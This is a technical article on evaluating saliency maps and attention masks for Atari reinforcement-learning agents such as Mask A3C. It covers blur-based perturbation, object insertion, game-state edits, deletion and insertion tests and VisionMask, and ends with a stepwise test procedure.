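The first part is the critic's own error, and the second is luck. Luck adds the same amount to every mask's error, so it cancels when one mask's error is subtracted from another's, but it can make their ratio misleading. If luck accounts for 400 and the total error rises from 450 to 900, the total doubles while the critic's own error rises tenfold, from 50 to 500. Restarting the game many times from the same saved position and averaging the returns gives an estimate of $V^\pi$, and so of how much of the error is luck.

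The rewards must be on the scale the critic was trained on. Itaya and colleagues limited each reward to between −1 and 1 when they trained the Action Q-Transformer, and Mott and colleagues did the same for their agent. Under that rule, a 20-point shark and a 50-point diver both count as 1, so comparing the critic's estimates with raw points would make the critic look very inaccurate. Anyone testing Mask A3C should check whether its code does the same. If a recording stops before the game ends, about the last 500 frames should be left out because their returns are incomplete. With a discount of 0.99, rewards more than 500 steps away count for less than 1% of their value.

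Unfamiliar features are a problem for this test too. An all-ones mask might double every value estimate, producing a large error even though the critic can still tell good situations from bad ones. To check for this, a builder can fit a straight line, $a + bV_M$, to the returns from half of the recorded games and measure the error on the other half. If the line removes most of the added error, the replacement mainly changed the scale of the estimates. If the error stays high, the critic has lost information about which situations are worth more, or can no longer use it.

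## Testing a map by blurring, covering or adding objects

You can also test a map by changing the input image instead of inverting a mask inside the network. If an agent uses the shark that a map highlights, hiding the shark should change the agent's action probabilities or value estimate, but hiding a similar patch of water should not.

### The blur method step by step

Greydanus and colleagues shrink each frame to 80 by 80 pixels and blur one small area at a time. For an area centred on pixel $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

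$$I' = I \odot (1 - G_{ij}) + B \odot G_{ij}.$$

Here $I$ is the original frame, and $B$ is the whole frame after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. $G_{ij}$ is a Gaussian centered on pixel $(i,j)$ with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, so it is close to 1 near that pixel and close to 0 far away. The altered frame therefore matches the blurred copy near the chosen pixel and the original farther away.

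The network runs on both frames with the same memory of earlier ones. If $u_a$ is the score of action $a$ before the softmax, the two saliency values at $(i,j)$ are

$$S_\pi = \tfrac12 \sum_a \bigl[u_a(I) - u_a(I')\bigr]^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac12 \bigl[V(I) - V(I')\bigr]^2.$$

Greydanus and colleagues repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction. That makes 256 positions, so a frame takes 257 forward passes, and the same passes produce both maps.

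The maps are fairly blurry. Suppose a ball is a single white pixel with brightness 1 on a black screen, and the spot $G$ peaks at 1. A blur centred on the ball lowers its brightness to about 0.02. A blur centred 5 pixels away still lowers it to 0.40, so the ball will probably appear on the map as a patch more than 10 pixels wide, over an eighth of the screen's width.

A simpler method is to cover each area with a grey square. Greydanus and colleagues rejected this because the square adds its own colours and edges, which might, for example, make an image classifier more confident that it sees an elephant. In Seaquest, a grey square in the water could look like an enemy submarine. The map would then be bright because of the square rather than what it covered.

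Blurring barely changes an area of uniform colour, though, so empty water always looks unimportant, even if the submarine is holding its fire because the water is empty. Mott and colleagues note that maps of this kind can't reveal decisions based on something absent from the frame.

Here is an invented example with three actions:

| Blurred area | Scores for "up", "down", "fire" | State value | $S_\pi$ | $S_V$ |
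|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 40 | | |
| Shark | 1.2, 1.0, 1.5 | 41 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Oxygen gauge | 1.7, 1.0, 0.5 | 46 | 0.045 | 18 |
| Spare lives | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 | 37 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The gauge has the largest effect on the critic. Blurring the spare lives raises every score by 1 and leaves the action probabilities unchanged, yet the policy map ranks the spare lives above the shark. Subtracting the average change from each score's change before squaring corrects this ranking. The policy values become 0.81 for the shark, 0.03 for the gauge and 0 for the spare lives.

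*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps For Explaining Atari Agents* warns of a similar ambiguity in Q-learning agents, whose outputs mix the value of the state with the value of each action. Mott and colleagues avoided the problem by using action probabilities instead of scores, but a map of probabilities becomes faint when the agent is nearly certain which action to take.

The two columns of saliency values also have different units, so the 18 for the gauge and the 0.82 for the shark don't show that the critic is more sensitive than the actor.

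### Comparing each mask with its blur map

The blur method uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so a builder can use it to check a built-in mask. For Mask A3C, the builder would compute $S_\pi$ and $S_V$ for a sample of frames, average each over the screen patch corresponding to each mask cell, and calculate the rank correlation of each with both masks.

The mismatched pairs, such as the policy mask and the value's blur map, are as informative as the matched ones. If the policy mask has a correlation of 0.60 with the policy's blur map and 0.58 with the value's, it marks areas that matter to the agent, but there is little evidence that it marks what matters specifically to the policy. The correlation with blur maps from unrelated frames is a useful baseline, since every map may be bright around the submarine.

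An attention mask and a blur map can differ for good reasons. Mott and colleagues describe "trip wires", spots that their agent watches even when they are empty. In Space Invaders, one trip wire follows the ship on each side, and the agent dodges when a bullet crosses either. The attention map is bright at an empty trip wire, but blurring that spot changes nothing. A blur map can also stay dark because of the agent's memory, as may have happened over the ball in Pong.

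Blurring the frame also changes Mask A3C's masks. Running the blurred frame again with the original masks held fixed would show how much of the blur's effect comes from the change in the masks.

The masks can't fully pass one outside check. The benchmark just mentioned compares five perturbation methods on four Atari games, and one of its two measures is how much the maps depend on the agent's learned parameters. Scrambling the output layer of Mask A3C's policy branch would make the agent play badly and change the blur map, but the policy mask for any given frame and memory would stay exactly the same, because the network computes the mask before that layer.

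Mott and colleagues judged by eye how well blur maps matched attention heads in Ms. Pac-Man. They did measure the effect of removing small attention weights, but this doesn't show which head serves the critic.

George (2021) trained several attention-based agents on four Atari games for the master's thesis *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, looked for overlap between their attention and their blur maps, and found much worse agreement.

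A rebuilt version of Mott and colleagues' agent mastered only one of four games, the racing game Enduro. Its attention mostly stayed in the same places from frame to frame, while the policy's blur map followed oncoming cars and the curve of the road. The value's blur map was mostly bright over the score. Another agent, with a transformer instead of the LSTM, played all four games well, but its attention was also mostly static. In Breakout, its blur map was bright at the entrance to the tunnel, but its attention showed no convincing sign of tunnelling.

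The best match came from an agent built on a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches. In Pong, its attention followed the ball.

George also judged the overlap by eye, and the colors in the thesis's attention maps could mislead. Each map runs from blue at its lowest weight to red at its highest. If 121 locations had weights between 0.0080 and 0.0085, the map would show strong contrasts even though the agent weighted the whole screen almost equally. George's agents trained for at most 60 million steps, compared with two billion in one of Mott and colleagues' comparisons, so their attention may not have finished developing.

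Static attention can still be useful to an agent, since a head that always attends to the same area passes on information about whatever appears there. But these agents show that good play and sensible blur maps don't guarantee an informative attention map.

### Adding a fish or a full oxygen gauge

Adding an object can test how the agent responds to something that wasn't there, which blurring misses. Itaya and colleagues tested Mask A3C in Seaquest by adding a fish to the image just after the submarine had destroyed one. Both masks became bright over the new fish. The submarine moved right in the next frame and attacked the fish in the frame after that. They concluded that fish contribute greatly to the agent's behaviour.

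In a second sequence, the submarine was low on oxygen and about to refill its tank when they added a picture of a full gauge after the second frame:

| Frames | Policy mask | Value mask | Submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | Dark over the gauge | Not bright over the whole gauge | Rising |
| 5 and 6 | Dark over the gauge | Bright over the whole gauge | Descending |

Itaya and colleagues noted that the policy mask responded at once and the value mask only later. They took this as evidence that the policy mask shows what contributes to behaviour in the current state, while the value mask shows a characteristic of the game "considering the time series".

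The submarine's movements don't fit this reading well. It kept rising for two frames after the policy mask had gone dark over the gauge, and it turned around when the *value* mask changed. The critic doesn't choose actions, so the value mask can't have caused the turn. The turn and the change in the value mask may both have come from the shared ConvLSTM, whose memory could take a few frames to register that the gauge was full.

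Another, simpler explanation is that the submarine's real tank refilled. Itaya and colleagues describe the submarine as rising to sea level in frames 3 and 4. If it reached the surface, the tank refilled, and the submarine would have dived again without the added gauge. The value mask would also have become bright over the full gauge, as it did in ordinary play. Running the game from the same saved position without the added gauge would show whether it made a difference.

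The fish sequence needs a similar comparison, because a submarine that fires often will sometimes hit an added fish by accident. If the submarine would have attacked in that direction a quarter of the time anyway, one attack is weak evidence, but eight attacks in ten trials would happen by chance only about 0.04% of the time. The agent's memory may also have held traces of the fish it had just destroyed.

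Neither sequence had a control object. If the masks also highlight a diver, or a meaningless shape of the same size, they may be responding to anything new. A diver would be a particularly good control because the submarine should pick it up, not shoot it.

Mott and colleagues ran a better version of the fish test. They added a fish on the left at the start of an episode, which never happens in training, and compared the result with the normal frames. Their agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish existed only in the image, so the shot couldn't destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is good evidence that the agent wasn't just replaying memorised moves, but it is a single published example without a control object, and it doesn't separate the policy from the value.

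### Changing the game instead of the picture

Editing the screen image to show a full gauge doesn't fill the tank in the game's underlying state. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen argue that researchers should instead change the game's state and let the game draw the new screen. They used Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games in which an experimenter can move objects and set variables.

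A survey of 90 papers found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. Forty claims offered an explanation for the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further evidence. In one of those three, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet right beside it. The agent passed the pellet without eating it.

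Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim about a map so that an experiment can contradict it. The claim should say which objects are bright on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results. They tested three such claims on A2C agents, using gradient maps, blur maps and maps made by hiding whole objects.

The claim about Breakout was that the agent recognises a half-finished tunnel and aims the ball at it. If so, the tunnel should stay bright on the map when the whole pattern of bricks moves sideways. Instead, its brightness depended on its position, decreasing when the bricks moved left and increasing when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original pattern of brightness.

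This counts against the claim about the agent more than against the map. An agent that has dug tunnels in only one place may really be less sensitive to a tunnel elsewhere, and a faithful map would then change as these maps did.

Amidar is a maze game somewhat like Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's character, so the agent might have been using it to choose its route. Atrey and colleagues tested this by resetting the displayed score to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or counting it down from 3,000. They ran 50 samples of 1,000 steps each. All four changes affected the agent's rewards, some much more than others, but the brightness of the score over time stayed close to the original pattern.

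For the maps made by hiding objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The paper describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant in its text, but its table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The correlations are weak whether or not they are significant, and the p-values were calculated as if successive time steps were independent.

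The map correctly showed that the score mattered, since changing the score disrupted play. But the map showed almost nothing about how the agent used the score or how badly a particular change would disrupt play.

**Enemies in Amidar.** Atrey and colleagues tested the impression that nearby enemies are brighter than distant ones, which would suggest that the agent watches for collisions. The object maps gave no consistent support for this. In the blur maps from normal play, all five enemies were brighter when they were closer, with correlations between distance and brightness ranging from −0.19 to −0.32. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the relationship was statistically significant for only one of the five. Some other feature of the game that varies with distance may have produced the pattern in normal play, although the experiment had less data for the other four enemies and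 could have missed a weak effect.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but can't explain its behaviour without other evidence. That seems right for claims about strategy, such as aiming or planning. A narrower claim, such as that the critic's estimate depends on the gauge, needs less additional evidence, and a blur map already partly tests it.

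Changing the game is especially useful for testing the critic, because the new state has a true value. A builder can lower the real oxygen level, play many games from that state, and check whether the critic's estimate changed as much as the average return did. If the builder instead pastes in a picture of a full gauge, the estimate should rise even though the submarine is about to explode.

Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes would not work well with recurrent agents because of their memory. Mask A3C is recurrent, so a builder should make one change per run and record several frames afterwards.

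### Deleting many pixels at once

Blurring one area at a time can miss information that appears in two places. Suppose a critic can estimate how far a Ms. Pac-Man game has progressed from either the score or the remaining pellets. Blurring one may not change the critic's value estimate because the other is still visible, so a blur map could be dark over both.

A *deletion test* removes more and more of the screen's pixels, from the brightest on the map to the darkest, and records the probability of the agent's original action. If the map is good, the probability should fall quickly. An *insertion test* starts from an empty screen and adds pixels in the same order, so a good map should make the probability rise quickly.

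The usual summary is the area under the curve. For example, suppose "up" has a probability of 0.80, and removing a quarter of the pixels at a time, in the map's order, lowers it to 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The area is 0.22. If a random order gives 0.70, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05, the area is 0.46. The map's area is smaller, so the pixels it ranks highest matter more to the choice of "up" than random ones do. For a state value, which isn't a probability, a builder can track the squared change in $V$ instead, which should rise quickly as pixels are removed in the map's order.

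Some researchers train a separate network to produce masks that do well on this kind of test. *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* freezes a trained agent and trains a mask to let through as little of the image as possible while keeping the agent's actions nearly the same when it sees only the masked image.

VisionMask, the method in *Why The Agent Made That Decision* by Zuo, Khan and colleagues, produces one mask $m_a$ per action. It builds two images from each frame $s$,

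$$s_a = s \odot m_a + r \odot (1 - m_a), \qquad \tilde s_a = s \odot (1 - m_a) + r \odot m_a,$$

where $r$ is a replacement such as the game's background colour. The agent itself stays frozen. Training rewards the mask network when:

- the image $s_a$ for the chosen action makes the agent choose that action;
- the images for the other actions give the chosen action a lower score;
- the leftover image $\tilde s_a$ leaves the agent with no preference among actions;
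- the masks cover about a set fraction of the screen.

The 2025 version of *Why The Agent Made That Decision* compares VisionMask with several other methods. In percentages, some of the results were:

| Method | Seaquest deletion (lower is better) | Seaquest insertion (higher is better) | Super Mario deletion | Super Mario insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues | 14.4 | 7.9 | 56.4 | 20.2 |
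| SARFA, which discounts effects on irrelevant actions | 7.6 | 8.7 | 55.6 | 21.4 |
| RISE, which applies random masks to the image | 8.1 | 29.0 | 18.9 | 38.0 |
| VisionMask | 6.4 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 67.6 |

The blur maps scored poorly on the insertion test. Zuo and colleagues argue that altering one place at a time ignores how features work together, and RISE's much better insertion scores fit that argument. But VisionMask had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained to optimize almost exactly what the two tests measure.

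A learned mask can also pass this kind of test without showing why the agent chose its action. The mask network receives the whole frame, so it could predict the agent's action and then reveal whichever pixels trigger that action most reliably. Zuo and colleagues offer some evidence against this. In one Super Mario frame, VisionMask highlighted a piranha plant, and removing the plant changed the agent's action from "left" to "jump right".

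VisionMask explains only actions. A value version could train a mask to keep $V$ unchanged when the agent sees only the selected part of the image, and to move $V$ towards its average over many frames when the agent sees only the rest. The average is the target because $V$ is a single number and has no equivalent of a policy with no preference among actions.

### Images the agent has never seen

In all these tests except changes to the game itself, the agent may be reacting only to unfamiliar input, as with an inverted mask. Atrey and colleagues object that the game could never produce blurred or covered frames, and that the network's output for them may not be meaningful.

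The objection that a method depends on unrealistic images has come up at each stage of this work. Greydanus and colleagues criticised gradient maps for following changes that lead away from realistic images, so they preferred blurring. Zuo and colleagues criticised blurring because the result might not be physically meaningful. But most of VisionMask's own images, with much of the screen painted over, could not occur in a game either.

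One reply is to choose replacements that look natural. Zuo and colleagues tried different values of $r$ and found that the background worked best. Painting water over a shark, for example, produces a frame that could easily occur in Seaquest. Because the same isn't true of the oxygen gauge, a builder should replace its reading with another valid level.

Another reply is to measure how much the strangeness of a blurred image changes the policy by itself. If blurring ten random patches of scenery changes the policy as much as blurring the shark does, the result for the shark is little evidence that the policy depends on it. Greydanus and colleagues also tested blur maps on the agents trained to read hint pixels. They knew these agents relied on the hints, and the maps highlighted them.

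A retraining test, like the one with equal attention weights, avoids showing the agent unfamiliar frames, because the agent trains on the altered ones. The builder deletes the pixels that are brightest in the map from every frame, trains a new agent on the altered frames, and compares its score with that of an agent trained with the same number of random pixels deleted. A lower score means that the deleted pixels held information the new agent couldn't easily get elsewhere.

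That reflects the game as much as the original agent. If the new critic learns to use the pellets after losing the score display, its estimates may be just as good, even though the old critic relied on the score. The shape of the deleted area can also reveal what was there, as with the inverted maps of Krauss and Yairi. For Mask A3C, each retraining run would take another $10^8$ steps, and the original network would have to run alongside the new one to determine which pixels to delete.

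Retraining is therefore better for finding out whether a region contains unique information. Making realistic changes to a trained agent's own frames is a more direct way to find out what that agent uses.

### A test procedure for both maps

A builder with a trained Mask A3C agent could run the following tests without retraining it.

1. Before looking at any maps, write down which objects should affect the policy and which should affect the state value, and in what situations. For example, lowering the oxygen gauge from half full to nearly empty should make "up" more probable and, if the submarine might not surface in time, lower the state value.
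2. Pick about 200 frames at random from recorded games. Compute the blur maps for both outputs, subtracting the average change from the action scores. Correlate each mask with both blur maps and with blur maps from unrelated frames.
3. In the same frames, paint background over the brightest object on each mask, and separately over an object of similar size that is dark on that mask. Record the change in action probabilities and in state value each time.
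4. From at least 30 saved positions, continue the game with an added shark, an added diver, a meaningless shape and no added object. Record both masks, both outputs and the agent's actions for the next ten frames.
5. Change the real oxygen level once per run. Check whether the action probabilities move as predicted, and compare the new state value with the average return from many continuations.
6. Repeat the tests on several agents trained from different random starting points, and report every result, including the frames where a mask and its blur map disagree.
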